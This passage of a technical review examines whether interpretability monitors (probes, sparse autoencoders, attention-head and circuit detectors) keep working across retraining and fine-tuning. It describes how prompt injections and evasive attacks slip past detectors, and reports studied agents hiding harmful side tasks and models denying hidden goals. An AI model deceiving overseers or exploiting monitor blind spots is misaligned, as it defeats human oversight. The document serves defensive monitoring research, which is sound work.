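These models come from different companies and differ in architecture and training data, so two runs that differ only in their seed should be easier to map onto each other. If two such runs compute the same function, the symmetries of the usual normalisation layers suggest that a rotation should be nearly enough to map one to the other, in which case the same rule would work for both tools. None of these studies compares a rotation with a general linear map on two such runs.

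### The text behind the map

To fit a map, a team runs the same text through both models and pairs up their activations. Two runs of one architecture split text into the same tokens, so the pairing requires no labels or special alignment. The team does need enough text, because a map with d input dimensions fitted to n paired activations will explain about d/n of the variance in pure noise on the text used to fit it.

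Kotama and colleagues connected a Pythia model to RWKV, a recurrent language model, both with streams 4,096 numbers wide. With 22,400 paired activations, a linear map fitted to noise alone would explain about 18% of the variance. Linear maps between almost any two layers of the models explained 62–94% on the text used to fit them, and maps between layers at the same depth did little better than the others. In a separate test with more data, linear maps between matching layers explained only about half the variance on new text. That is a lot for such different architectures, but far from a complete translation.

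The amount of text varied widely between studies. For most of their maps, Chen and colleagues used up to about 92 million tokens of web text. Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 short texts with one activation each, or about three activations per dimension for Llama. They needed ridge regression, which adds a penalty α on large weights to keep the map from fitting noise. Along each independent direction of variation, this penalty shrinks the fitted weights by a factor of

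> s / (s + α)

where s is the sum of the squared (centred) activations along that direction. A common property has a large s and passes through almost untouched. A property present in one text in 10,000 would appear about once in 12,800 texts, so the penalty would shrink its direction towards zero. A Procrustes rotation doesn't shrink anything, but it has almost no information about where to send such a direction, so it sends it somewhere nearly arbitrary.

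The failures in these studies fit this explanation. Maps that explained 48–70% of the variance on new neutral text explained only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Language steering transferred better for languages that are common in the web text used to train the map. Chen and colleagues got weak results when they tried to transfer vectors that make a chat model follow formatting instructions. They suspect the cause is the special tokens that mark conversation turns, which were absent from the map's training data. Kotama and colleagues trained their more flexible, nonlinear map on short instructions and answers, and their combined models became much worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

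For monitoring, the text used to fit the map should therefore resemble the text the monitor will run on, including chat formatting and, if possible, examples of the behaviour it is meant to catch. These examples don't need labels, and a team with plenty of labelled ones can train a new probe on the second run instead of using the map. Transfer is most attractive when examples of the behaviour are scarce, but that is also when the map is least likely to send the relevant direction to the right place in the second model.

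## How training choices and later updates affect stability

Attention heads recur more reliably across training runs if the optimiser uses weight decay, which pulls weights slightly towards zero at every step. AdamW, which *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) calls a standard baseline in modern deep learning, updates each weight w as follows:

> new w = w − ηu − ηλw

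Here u is Adam's usual step, η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. An older method adds λw to the gradient before Adam rescales it, so weights with large gradients decay less. AdamW keeps the decay separate, so it decays all weights at the same rate.

Bali and colleagues used weight decay (λ = 0.1) in their AdamW runs and none in their Adam runs. Without decay the two optimisers are identical, so the experiment compares training with and without decay. Decay clearly raised head stability in all the attention-only models and in 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs, but the gains were small in 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. Perplexity hardly changed, so the extra stability does not seem to hurt performance.

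The 8-layer result is more trustworthy than the 12-layer one. The published settings for the 12-layer models give Adam half the learning rate of AdamW, so some of the 12-layer gain could come from the learning rate. There are also only five runs with each optimizer.

### Are large query weights the cause?

Bali and colleagues suspected that heads become unstable when their weights grow unchecked, because layers with larger query weights tended to have lower stability. In the 18 configurations with at least four layers, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. The correlations of 1 or −1 in the 2-layer models are uninformative because a straight line always fits two points.

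All 18 correlations are negative, but each is calculated from only 4, 8 or 12 layers, and only four would be statistically significant on their own. The correlations also aren't independent. Stability dips near the middle of the deeper models, so anything that peaks there would correlate negatively with it, whatever the reason.

Their check on the cause is inconclusive. They found that AdamW makes the heads' outputs smaller, but output size depends mainly on the value and output matrices, while the query weights affect only where a head attends.

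Smaller query weights could raise the stability score without making heads any easier to find again, because they bring a head's attention scores closer together and so spread its attention more evenly. Suppose two heads each attend to 20 tokens, and each scores a different token 5 points above the rest. Each head puts 89% of its attention on its top token, and the two attention patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.01. Halving the query weights reduces the lead to 2.5 points and the top token's share to 39%, and raises the similarity to 0.25, although the two heads still have different top tokens. The corrected score suggested earlier, which subtracts a head's similarity to its neighbours in the same layer, would show how much of the gain comes only from attention being spread more evenly.

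The size of the query weights is also a poor guide to the attention scores. Doubling a head's query matrix and halving its key matrix leaves the scores unchanged. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) describes a network in which a learned gain exactly cancelled changes in the query weights, so the queries stayed the same size.

Weight decay might also affect stability by lowering the rank of the query-key matrices, an effect that *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports in Llama-2 models. A head with a lower-rank matrix uses fewer directions to compute its attention scores, so there may be fewer distinct patterns it could learn.

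Another possibility is that weight decay erases the random starting weights. Bali and colleagues trained the smaller models on five sequences at a time, which makes about 390,000 steps if each sequence fills the 1,024-token context. Over that many steps at their settings, decay alone would shrink a starting weight to about 2% of its original value, whereas nothing removes it without decay. The starting weights are a main source of differences between runs, so runs that lose them could well end up more alike. Bali and colleagues didn't test this. Comparing runs that apply decay only to the query and key matrices with runs that apply it only to the other weights would help narrow down the cause.

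### Do these results apply to current models?

AdamW is already standard, so the runs with weight decay are the better guide to current models. Most developers have probably already made the improvement that Bali and colleagues recommend.

It's less clear whether models trained on 2 to 9 billion tokens can represent models trained on far more. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), query and key weights stopped growing only at around 120–180 billion tokens, when weight decay began to outweigh the gradient updates. But decay acts once per step, and the smaller models took roughly five times as many steps as the whole OPEN-1B run, which had about 81,000. Depending on the learning rates, the smaller models may have reached the same balance with much less text.

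Changes in architecture are a bigger obstacle. Some newer models normalise each query and key to a fixed size and then multiply it by learned gains, so the size of the query matrix no longer affects attention. If weight decay also applies to the gains, it can shrink some of them almost to zero. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) found that 15% of these gains had fallen below 0.05 by the end of a public 1-billion-parameter run, mostly in the first layer, and 21% in a 7-billion-parameter model. In the 8-layer model of Bali and colleagues, the first layer had the most stable heads, but this may not hold in models with learned gains.

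The timing of weight decay also affects the size of the weights. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, and with decay only early in training. When the decay stopped, the weights were 12–16% as large as in a run without decay, and at the end of training they were still 60–66% as large. None of these three studies measured head stability, so they show only that current training recipes differ in ways that might affect it.

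### Runs that go wrong

*Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay led to more frequent loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in training loss, under five normalisation schemes. A training recipe could therefore make typical runs more alike and also produce more unusual ones.

Only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model had such spikes among the PolyPythias runs. Van der Wal and colleagues report that these were also the only runs whose accuracy on any of four benchmarks was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. The spikes occurred in 2 of 50 runs overall and 2 of 10 at the largest size, too few to tell whether larger models are at greater risk.

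The weights of these two runs became unusual long before their scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues calculated statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as overall size and variance, and used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Healthy runs went through the states in order. The two outliers entered the third state too early, skipped the fourth, and later fell back to an earlier one. In healthy runs, the overall size of the weights decreased during the step that the outliers missed.

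This isn't yet a practical early warning, because predicting a run's final performance from its states required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The study also doesn't compare the runs' attention heads or residual streams, so it can't show whether a monitor that works on healthy runs would fail on these two. Still, a team that sees loss spikes in a new run has good reason to retest its tools rather than assume the run is typical.

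### Drift during a single training run

Most monitors need to work on a later version of the same model, not a new training run. If the new version starts from the old one's weights, it inherits the old coordinates and head numbering, so monitoring tools are much more likely to keep working. A new version number doesn't guarantee this, because the developer may have retrained the model from random weights.

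Van der Wal and colleagues measured the angle between probes for linguistic properties at successive checkpoints. The angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000, and then fell to around 20° by the end of training. It roughly followed the learning rate, so the late drop may partly reflect smaller updates rather than a more stable representation. Further training at a higher learning rate could increase the angle again.

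A 20° angle between probes from neighbouring checkpoints could come from drift in the model, noise from training a new probe at each checkpoint, or both. Two probes trained on the same checkpoint might differ by several degrees. Comparing checkpoints that are further apart would distinguish drift from this noise, because only drift accumulates. If the model drifted 20° in a new random direction at each checkpoint, ten such turns would add up to about 57°.

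In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann compared two distant checkpoints of one Pythia-70m run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. An SAE trained on one checkpoint had an explained variance of 0.91 on that checkpoint and −0.86 on the other. Rotating the activations to align the checkpoints raised the second score to 0.73, still well below 0.91. In a toy model, two checkpoints that were later and closer together (steps 30,000 and 58,000) scored 0.90–0.95 without rotation.

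The Pythia pair is close to a worst case, because step 3,000 is only 2% of the way through training. McCann also reports that the fitted rotation was about half as far from the identity matrix as a rotation between separate runs. By the formula in the previous section, the average direction would have turned by about 44°, compared with about 90° between separate runs.

But that distance is a poor measure of drift. At the toy model's input embedding, the rotation was almost as far from the identity as a random one, yet the SAE still worked there without the rotation. This is probably because the activations there use few directions, so the fitted rotation is nearly arbitrary in the others. The 44° may therefore overstate how far the directions in use have moved.

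### Probes after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's coordinates far less than retraining from scratch does. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, joined the lower layers of base models to the upper layers of their fine-tuned versions, and vice versa. Joining models from separate training runs generally requires a fitted map between them, but all of these combined models wrote fluent text without one.

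*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether a probe for harmful requests still works after such updates. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by distillation (here, fine-tuning on 800,000 examples curated with the stronger model DeepSeek-R1). In the table, the AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, and the angle is how far the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned.

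| Base model | AUC on base | AUC on distilled model | Angle | AUC on chat model | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 35° | 0.872 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35° | 0.925 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31° | 0.926 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 31° | 0.938 | 17° |

The probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models, even where the direction had turned by 35°. If rotation were the only source of loss, a turn of 30° would leave cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the classes. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88–98% of what a newly trained probe could achieve, which in every family was more than expected from the angles. A probe's output depends only on the part of the activation that lies along its weights, so turning into directions orthogonal to those weights doesn't affect it.

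Tsatsos also looked at models that had undergone only reinforcement learning. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, so they had changed too little to provide a useful test.

These results are encouraging, but AUC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts. It stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, even though that would cause more false alarms at a fixed threshold in deployment. On a second set of prompts, the base probes at their default threshold wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and the same probes flagged 38–68% on the distilled models. A team that keeps its old probe therefore needs to reset the threshold. The false alarms also suggest that the probes partly detect alarming language, which may survive an update more easily than a subtler property.

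How well a probe transfers between model versions also depends on which token positions it uses. Laubrock trained probes to distinguish human from AI writing in six base models, moved them between the base and post-trained versions, and measured their performance by d′, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. Probes using activations from the text itself lost at most 0.15 on average at any depth. Probes at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, lost 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network. For scale, a fall in d′ from 3.0 to 1.5 lowers the AUC from about 0.98 to 0.86.

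The small losses on the text are partly a ceiling effect, because many of those probes separated the classes perfectly. But no probe on the text lost more than 0.16, even on short chat messages, which were harder to classify, so the contrast between the two positions looks real. Newly trained probes also did worse at the last position after post-training in four of the six model families, on at least one set of texts, so retraining a probe doesn't always recover the loss.

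Laubrock's results probably help explain why Tsatsos found so little loss. Tsatsos's probes read the last eight tokens of the request, without chat formatting. They therefore resemble Laubrock's probes on the text more than those at the answer position. A monitor that reads the point where a chat model begins its reply could perform much worse.

### SAE features can keep their direction and change their use

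In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to the matching chat models. Switching from ordinary text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added only another 2–3%, so most of the loss came from the new kind of text. SAEs don't transfer this well for every model. Tsatsos cites earlier work in which an SAE trained on the base Mistral-7B recovered nearly as much of the chat model's performance as the chat model's own SAE, while one trained on a first-generation Gemma base model reconstructed the chat model poorly.

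A feature can survive fine-tuning and still respond to different inputs. Galichin and colleagues selected tokens whose activations in the two models had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13–17% of tokens in the median model. On these tokens, 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. This overlap is hard to interpret without knowing what share of active features two equally different activations within one model would have in common.

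Their case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B is stronger evidence. From each of the base and chat models, they chose the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests. Only five features were on both lists. They then used each list to approximate the direction that controls refusal, and removed each approximation from the chat model. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's features, but only to about 70% with the base model's.

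A team that chose its features using the base model would therefore have missed most of the features that matter for refusal after fine-tuning, even though the same SAE contained them. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, since the chat model's prompts used a chat template and the base model's used a simpler format. The features also came from the last token before the reply, where Laubrock found the largest changes.

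Repeated updates could do more damage than a single one. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed SAEs through successive generations of retraining. In Gemma's middle layer, probes that used a few SAE features got worse in later generations, but fine-tuning the SAE substantially reduced the damage. Results in other layers were mixed.

### Attention heads after fine-tuning

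Fine-tuning doesn't reorder a model's heads, so a team can start by checking the same head in the same layer, which often still does the same job. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites one study in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking entities, and another in which preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, left an old ability in place but bypassed it. Monitoring could miss the second kind of change, because the old components could look the same while the model's behaviour no longer depended on them.

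Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions and compared which attention heads were in a circuit before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, kept about 52% of the original circuit's heads, and reinforcement learning kept about 68%. In the runs that learned the task best, the figures were 59% and 72.5%.

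These overlaps should be compared with chance, because the original circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 heads. The circuit after supervised fine-tuning had about 265 heads, and a random set of that size would include 46% of the original ones on average. For reinforcement learning, the chance figure is about 51%. The 52% overlap is therefore barely above chance, and the 68% overlap is only moderately above it.

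This might mean that fine-tuning reorganised the circuit, or that the search is unreliable. As earlier sections showed, repeated searches can return different circuits for the same model, and Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report a repeat search as a control. Their methods section describes the reinforcement-learning model as a continuation of the fine-tuned one. If so, more training brought the circuit closer to the original, which could be a real recovery or search noise.

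New heads can also become important. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares circuits before and after post-training for reasoning and identifies heads that are active only in the later circuit. It then ablates those heads to test whether the model's new performance depends on them. A team that rechecks only the heads on its old list would miss these, so it needs to search the whole model again after a major update.

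## Choosing what to monitor

A team may need three things from the signal it monitors. The signal has to reveal the behaviour in the current model without too many false alarms. The team has to be able to find the same signal in its next model. Sometimes the signal also has to show why the model acted as it did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, noted in a 2025 essay that the law requires explanations for some kinds of decision.

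Stability across training runs mainly affects whether the team can find the same signal in another run. A head that forms in only one run can still be a good monitor for that run, and may even explain the run's behaviour. Some heads form in every run but are useless for monitoring, such as the many that attend to the first token whatever the text says.

### The work a new model requires

A probe that a team retrains on each new model needs labelled examples, but the models don't need to share coordinates. The table assumes that the new model started from its own random weights.

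| What the team monitors | Work for the new model | What has to recur |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream probe, refitted | Run the labelled texts through the model and train a new probe | Readable information about the property |
| Residual-stream probe, mapped | Run unlabelled text through both models and fit a map | The property, in a direction the map can find |
| Head chosen by its number | Search again from scratch | The head's function and, by luck, its number |
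| Head chosen by a functional test | Rerun the test and confirm the heads it selects | At least one head with the same function |
| Circuit | Repeat the circuit search and validate the result | The functions of several components and the links between them |

All five also need a new alarm threshold.

Refitting a probe often takes less work than expected, because many labels describe the text and not the model. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on more than a million labelled chunks of conversation, some of them written by other models. They ran the text through Beam-501B, the model they wanted to monitor, and collected its activations. A team with such a dataset can run the same text through its next model and train a new probe without relabelling anything.

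In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a deception dataset for reuse. Most of the falsehoods in its 163,016 transcripts contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so their labels don't depend on which model processes them. They trained probes on the dataset for nine models. The probes did far worse on the smallest model in each family, so good labels don't guarantee a good probe.

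Labels for a model's own behaviour are harder to reuse. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) tested probes moved between models from four families, including probes that predict whether a model will change its answer to match the user's opinion. On one set of prompts, nearly all the loss in accuracy came from the models giving in on different prompts (agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.26) rather than from a badly mapped direction. Two runs of one architecture might agree more, but they can also answer individual questions differently, so a team that monitors behaviour should label the new model's own responses.

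An old probe can be mapped to a new model without new labels. Alpman and Altun did this by fitting a Procrustes rotation to 600 unlabelled sentences. On tasks where the label depends only on the prompt, the mapped probes kept 94–99.5% of the above-chance AUC of probes trained on the new model. More flexible maps fitted the sentences better but transferred the probes less well, because they shrank some directions more than others.

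Even so, a modest number of labels can replace the map. In a test with unsafe requests, the mapped probes did about as well as probes trained on 4 labelled examples from the new model. In a test with mathematics problems, it took 57 labelled examples to do about as well as the mapped probes. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the probes when the original labelled texts are still available.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred reference texts, without fitting a map between models. Any model can process the same references, so a probe trained on these angles can be applied to models of any width. On two safety datasets, such probes had AUCs of 0.95 and 0.88 on the model they were trained on, and 0.86 and 0.84 on a new model.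 Transfer sometimes failed even though a probe trained on the new model detected the property well. Alpman and Altun found that their rotation did better than this method.

### Probes for misuse and deception

Google has deployed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The weighted error below counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

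| Detector | Weighted error | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed attacks written to evade detection | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 2.0% | 6% | 21% | 0.7% |
| The probe they selected | 2.6% | 3% | 42% | 1.2% |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 6.2% | 99% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 8.6% | 2% | 14% | 13.6% |

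The selected probe averages its scores over short windows of text and keeps the highest average. Its error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash for the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either detector alone, although the error bars are wide.

The performance of the two linear probes depends heavily on how they combine scores from different tokens. Averaging over a whole prompt dilutes the signal from a short attack in a million tokens of code. The running average, which Anthropic researchers proposed for probes in 2025, catches those attacks but raises far more false alarms. A team that refits the simple averaging probe and tests it only on short prompts could conclude that its monitor still worked after the move, and then miss nearly every attack in long prompts.

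Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a linear probe that reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. On about 7,000 attempts to extract information about weapons of mass destruction, the probe was nearly as robust as separate classifier models. The probe's errors were also less correlated with the classifiers' errors than the classifiers' errors were with one another. This is useful because two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their errors were fully independent, but 10% if they missed the same attacks.

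The Beam probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a monitor that used another large language model, Kimi K3, to read the text caught 72.7%. Alfano and colleagues set both to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations. The comparison probably favours the probe, because the same automated process labelled both its training data and the test data. The speed result is easier to trust. With 64 simultaneous users and one extra GPU for the probe, Beam's output slowed by only 0.6%.

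Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the probes' training transcripts looked little like the test cases. They gave AI agents an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one, then asked each agent after every step whether it had done anything the user hadn't asked for. The probes read the agent's activations while it denied this. On two collections of such tasks, the best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' actions.

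Those small gaps in AUC correspond to larger differences in detection at low false-alarm rates. With thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model had a detection rate for harmful steps 25–28 percentage points higher than the Kimi K3 monitor's. Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high for agents that take many steps. If errors on different steps were independent, an honest agent would trigger at least one false alarm in about 39% of 50-step tasks.

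They also tested eight models that had acquired a hidden goal through other training. When a model denied having its goal, a typical probe separated true denials from false ones with an AUC of 0.91. A much simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying that it lied, did just as well. This method needs no labelled data or training, so a team should try it on a new model before building anything more elaborate.

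Some other deception probes have failed badly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier probes with AUCs of 0.96–0.999 on strategic deception, but also a separate study in which the average AUC across four models fell to 0.376 on unfamiliar tasks after reinforcement learning. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

The information may still be there after such a failure. In the study's experiments, truth probes trained only on cooperative answers scored near zero in some tests where probes trained on both cooperative and deceptive answers scored 1.000. The first probes had apparently learned something that matched the truth only when the model cooperated.

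*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) likewise treats training data as the main difference between eight earlier linear probes. A team that retrains its probe on the same flawed dataset for every new model will get a similarly flawed probe each time, however stable the residual stream is.

### Detectors that read particular heads

*Attention Tracker* (2024) detects prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model has to process, such as a web page. In some heads, an injection draws attention away from the user's original instruction. The method finds these heads with a functional test:

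1. Run normal prompts and prompts with injections through the model.
2. For each head, record how much attention goes to the original instruction.
3. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these values, separately for the normal prompts (N) and the attacks (A).
4. Keep the head if μ_N − kσ_N > μ_A + kσ_A, where k sets how strict the test is.

For example, suppose a head gives the instruction 60% of its attention on normal prompts and 30% under attack, with standard deviations of 5 and 6 points. With k = 2, the test compares 50 with 42, so the head passes. With k = 3, it compares 45 with 48, so the head fails. The test doesn't use the head's index, so a team can run the same test on a new model.

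*Attention Tracker* reports that the selected heads also work on other datasets and attacks. Because that claim covers only new text in the same model, a team can't infer from it that a new training run will have such heads. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) replaces the single alarm threshold with a small trained classifier, which a team would have to refit for each new model.

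*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared Attention Tracker with residual-stream probes on the same prompts. It used 2,000 attacks on each of two models and separated the attacks that the model obeyed from those it didn't. The figures are AUCs for distinguishing attacks from 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Detector | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
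|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker (selected heads) | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PIShield (stream probe for the presence of an injection) | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Exposure probe (stream probe for an injection in a tool's output) | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

The attention heads did best on the attacks that matter most. Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield responds when the model recognises an attack, which is also when the model is likely to ignore it. Attention Tracker measures whether the model attends to the injected text as it prepares its answer.

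Some of the difference could come from the attacks. To get more successful attacks, the researchers added a sentence to some of them telling the model to treat the injected instruction as the controlling request. These strengthened attacks make up 41% of the successful ones for Gemma, so a detector might respond to the extra sentence. But they make up only 7% for Qwen, where the pattern is just as clear.

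What a monitor is trained to predict can matter more than which part of the model it reads, so heads are not necessarily better than the stream. The exposure probe also reads the stream, yet it does better on successful attacks than on failed ones in both models. *BASIS* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison because both of its detectors read attention heads. Gupta and Tembey report that the detector for the presence of an injection was perfect at that task but had an AUC of only 0.71 for predicting which attacks would succeed, while a detector trained on success reached 0.95.

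Head detectors also need extra computation to read the full attention pattern, because fast implementations of attention never store it. Residual-stream activations are already available as the model runs.

A monitor can also use something between single heads and the residual stream, such as attention or MLP outputs. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the combined attention outputs of all layers, on the MLP outputs, and on the residual stream. They scored the probes with a version of AUC that gives more weight to low false-alarm rates. For requests about chemical weapons, probes on MLP outputs beat those on the residual stream by 12, 6.6 and 10.9 points in three models. For requests about biological weapons, the better of the attention and MLP probes beat the residual stream probe by 1.5 to 3.6 points.

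This is surprising, because a probe that reads the stream at every layer can recover what each layer added by subtracting one layer's stream from the next. The stream therefore contains most of the information, but it is probably harder for a simple probe to learn from, perhaps because a few large directions dominate. Each layer has one MLP output and one combined attention output, so a team can refit probes on these outputs for a new model without matching any heads.

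The best place to read a property may differ from the best place to change it. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), removing harmfulness directions worked better when the directions came from probes on the residual stream than from probes on attention outputs. Using the residual-stream directions raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 89% to 94%.

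### Representations or mechanisms?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott say they think researchers should stop concentrating on small parts of a model. They compare a language model to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking single molecules. They favour looking for patterns across many neurons at once, and quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work "at the level of most invariances".

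Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the field's past results as part of their case. Google DeepMind researchers spent months identifying components for one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to understand will leave out rare cases, where many of the risks lie.

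Detection work since then mostly supports them, because the monitors that companies describe for production use are probes and text classifiers, not circuits. But their point about rare cases also applies to probes, since the linear probe was also a simple summary that left something out, and it missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

Defenders of mechanistic work have a different goal, which Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* as uncovering the causal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. A probe can read a signal that plays no part in that behaviour. For example, PIShield's scores are often high even when the model ignores the injection, which could mislead an investigator.

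Researchers can look for causes more directly in attention heads, by changing one and seeing what happens. *Heads of Security* (2026), for example, makes models more robust to injections by learning how strongly to gate their attention heads. But testing a single head can give misleading results, because other components may compensate for its removal, and some runs divide one job among several heads.

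Causal tests can also target the residual stream instead of single heads. Adding or removing a direction in the stream can show that the direction affects behaviour, but not which component wrote it. To identify the component, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares the evidence for refusal in the stream immediately before and after each attention or MLP update, and checks whether the change is larger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. A team could repeat this on any new model because it depends on the order of the updates, not on head numbers.

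The other dispute is whether a circuit has to recur across training runs before anyone relies on it. Bali and colleagues call this a prerequisite for using circuits in oversight, and warn that circuits from a single run may be "stochastic artifacts". For example, they say that if a model is trained on data about a disease and its circuit doesn't appear in other runs, nobody should treat it as an account of how the disease works.

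That example is convincing, but it concerns a claim about the world, and a claim about one model needs different evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that explanations in this field are about a particular model and that researchers can judge them by how well they fit it. By that standard, a circuit that exists in only one run can be a correct explanation of that run. An engineer investigating why a deployed model leaked a password needs to know what happened in that model, even if a retrained copy would leak it differently.

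Bali and colleagues are right to ask for more than one training run for a standing monitor, but the same circuit may not have to appear in each run. A team can rely on a search procedure that succeeds in every run, as Xu's did, even if it finds different heads each time.

### Moving a monitor to a newly trained model

Suppose a team monitors model A for prompt injection with a residual-stream probe and a group of attention heads. The team has 4,000 labelled prompts and has just trained model B, which has the same architecture. Any number in this example without a named source is invented.

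1. Find out where B's weights came from. If B is a fine-tuned version of A, the team should test the old monitor first, although Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning often makes probes unreliable. If B started from random weights, the old probe should be close to useless on it. An AUC of 0.95 without any retraining would be a reason to check B's training records.

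2. Set aside test data and check the labels. The team reserves 1,000 prompts from sources that don't appear in the other 3,000. Whether a prompt contains an injection doesn't depend on the model, but whether the attack succeeds does, so the team runs all the prompts through B and labels its responses. Two people then label the same 200 responses separately. If they often disagree, the team needs a clearer definition of success before it trains anything.

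3. Train new probes on B. The team tries several layers, as well as the attention and MLP outputs, and keeps some of the 3,000 prompts for choosing between them. A nonlinear probe has its own random seed, so it's worth training several copies, but Kramár and colleagues gained far more from a better probe design than from picking the best seed. The team then compares the chosen probe with a classifier that only counts words. In Alpman and Altun's tests, a word-based classifier had an AUC of 0.996 on prompts from a familiar source and 0.59 on prompts from a new one. If B's probe falls as sharply on the reserved prompts, it has probably learned the style of the training data.

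4. Map the old probe only if labels are scarce. This team has enough and can skip the step. A team with 40 labelled prompts could fit a rotation on unlabelled text that resembles its real traffic, move the probe by the transfer rule for probes, and test it on those 40. With 20 examples of each kind, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the test can show that the probe is useful but not that it is as good as the old one.

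5. Run the functional test for heads again. The team ignores the head numbers from A and searches all of B's layers, then checks the selected heads on attacks that the search didn't use. It also ablates them as a group and compares the effect on B's behaviour with that of ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers. If no heads pass, the team still has the probe.

6. Set the alarm threshold on harmless traffic from the place where B will run. With 10,000 such prompts and a target of 1% false alarms, the team puts the threshold just below the 100 highest scores. With only 200 prompts, two unusual ones would decide it. A second sample of 10,000 should produce roughly 100 alarms again, and 300 would mean that the traffic varies too much for one sample to set the threshold.

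7. Measure the misses separately for each kind of attack. The team tests long prompts, conversations with many turns, and attacks that people have written specifically to evade the monitor. If the probe catches 90 of 100 successful attacks of one kind, its true rate is probably between about 83% and 95%. The team also counts how many attacks both the probe and the heads miss, because a head detector that catches the probe's misses may be worth its extra cost.

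8. Look for a circuit only if someone needs an explanation. The team repeats the search with several sets of prompts, keeps the components that most searches find, and confirms by ablation that B relies on them. If A's circuit doesn't reappear, the new monitor can stay in place as long as it passed the earlier tests, but the team can no longer use its explanation of A's behaviour to explain B's.
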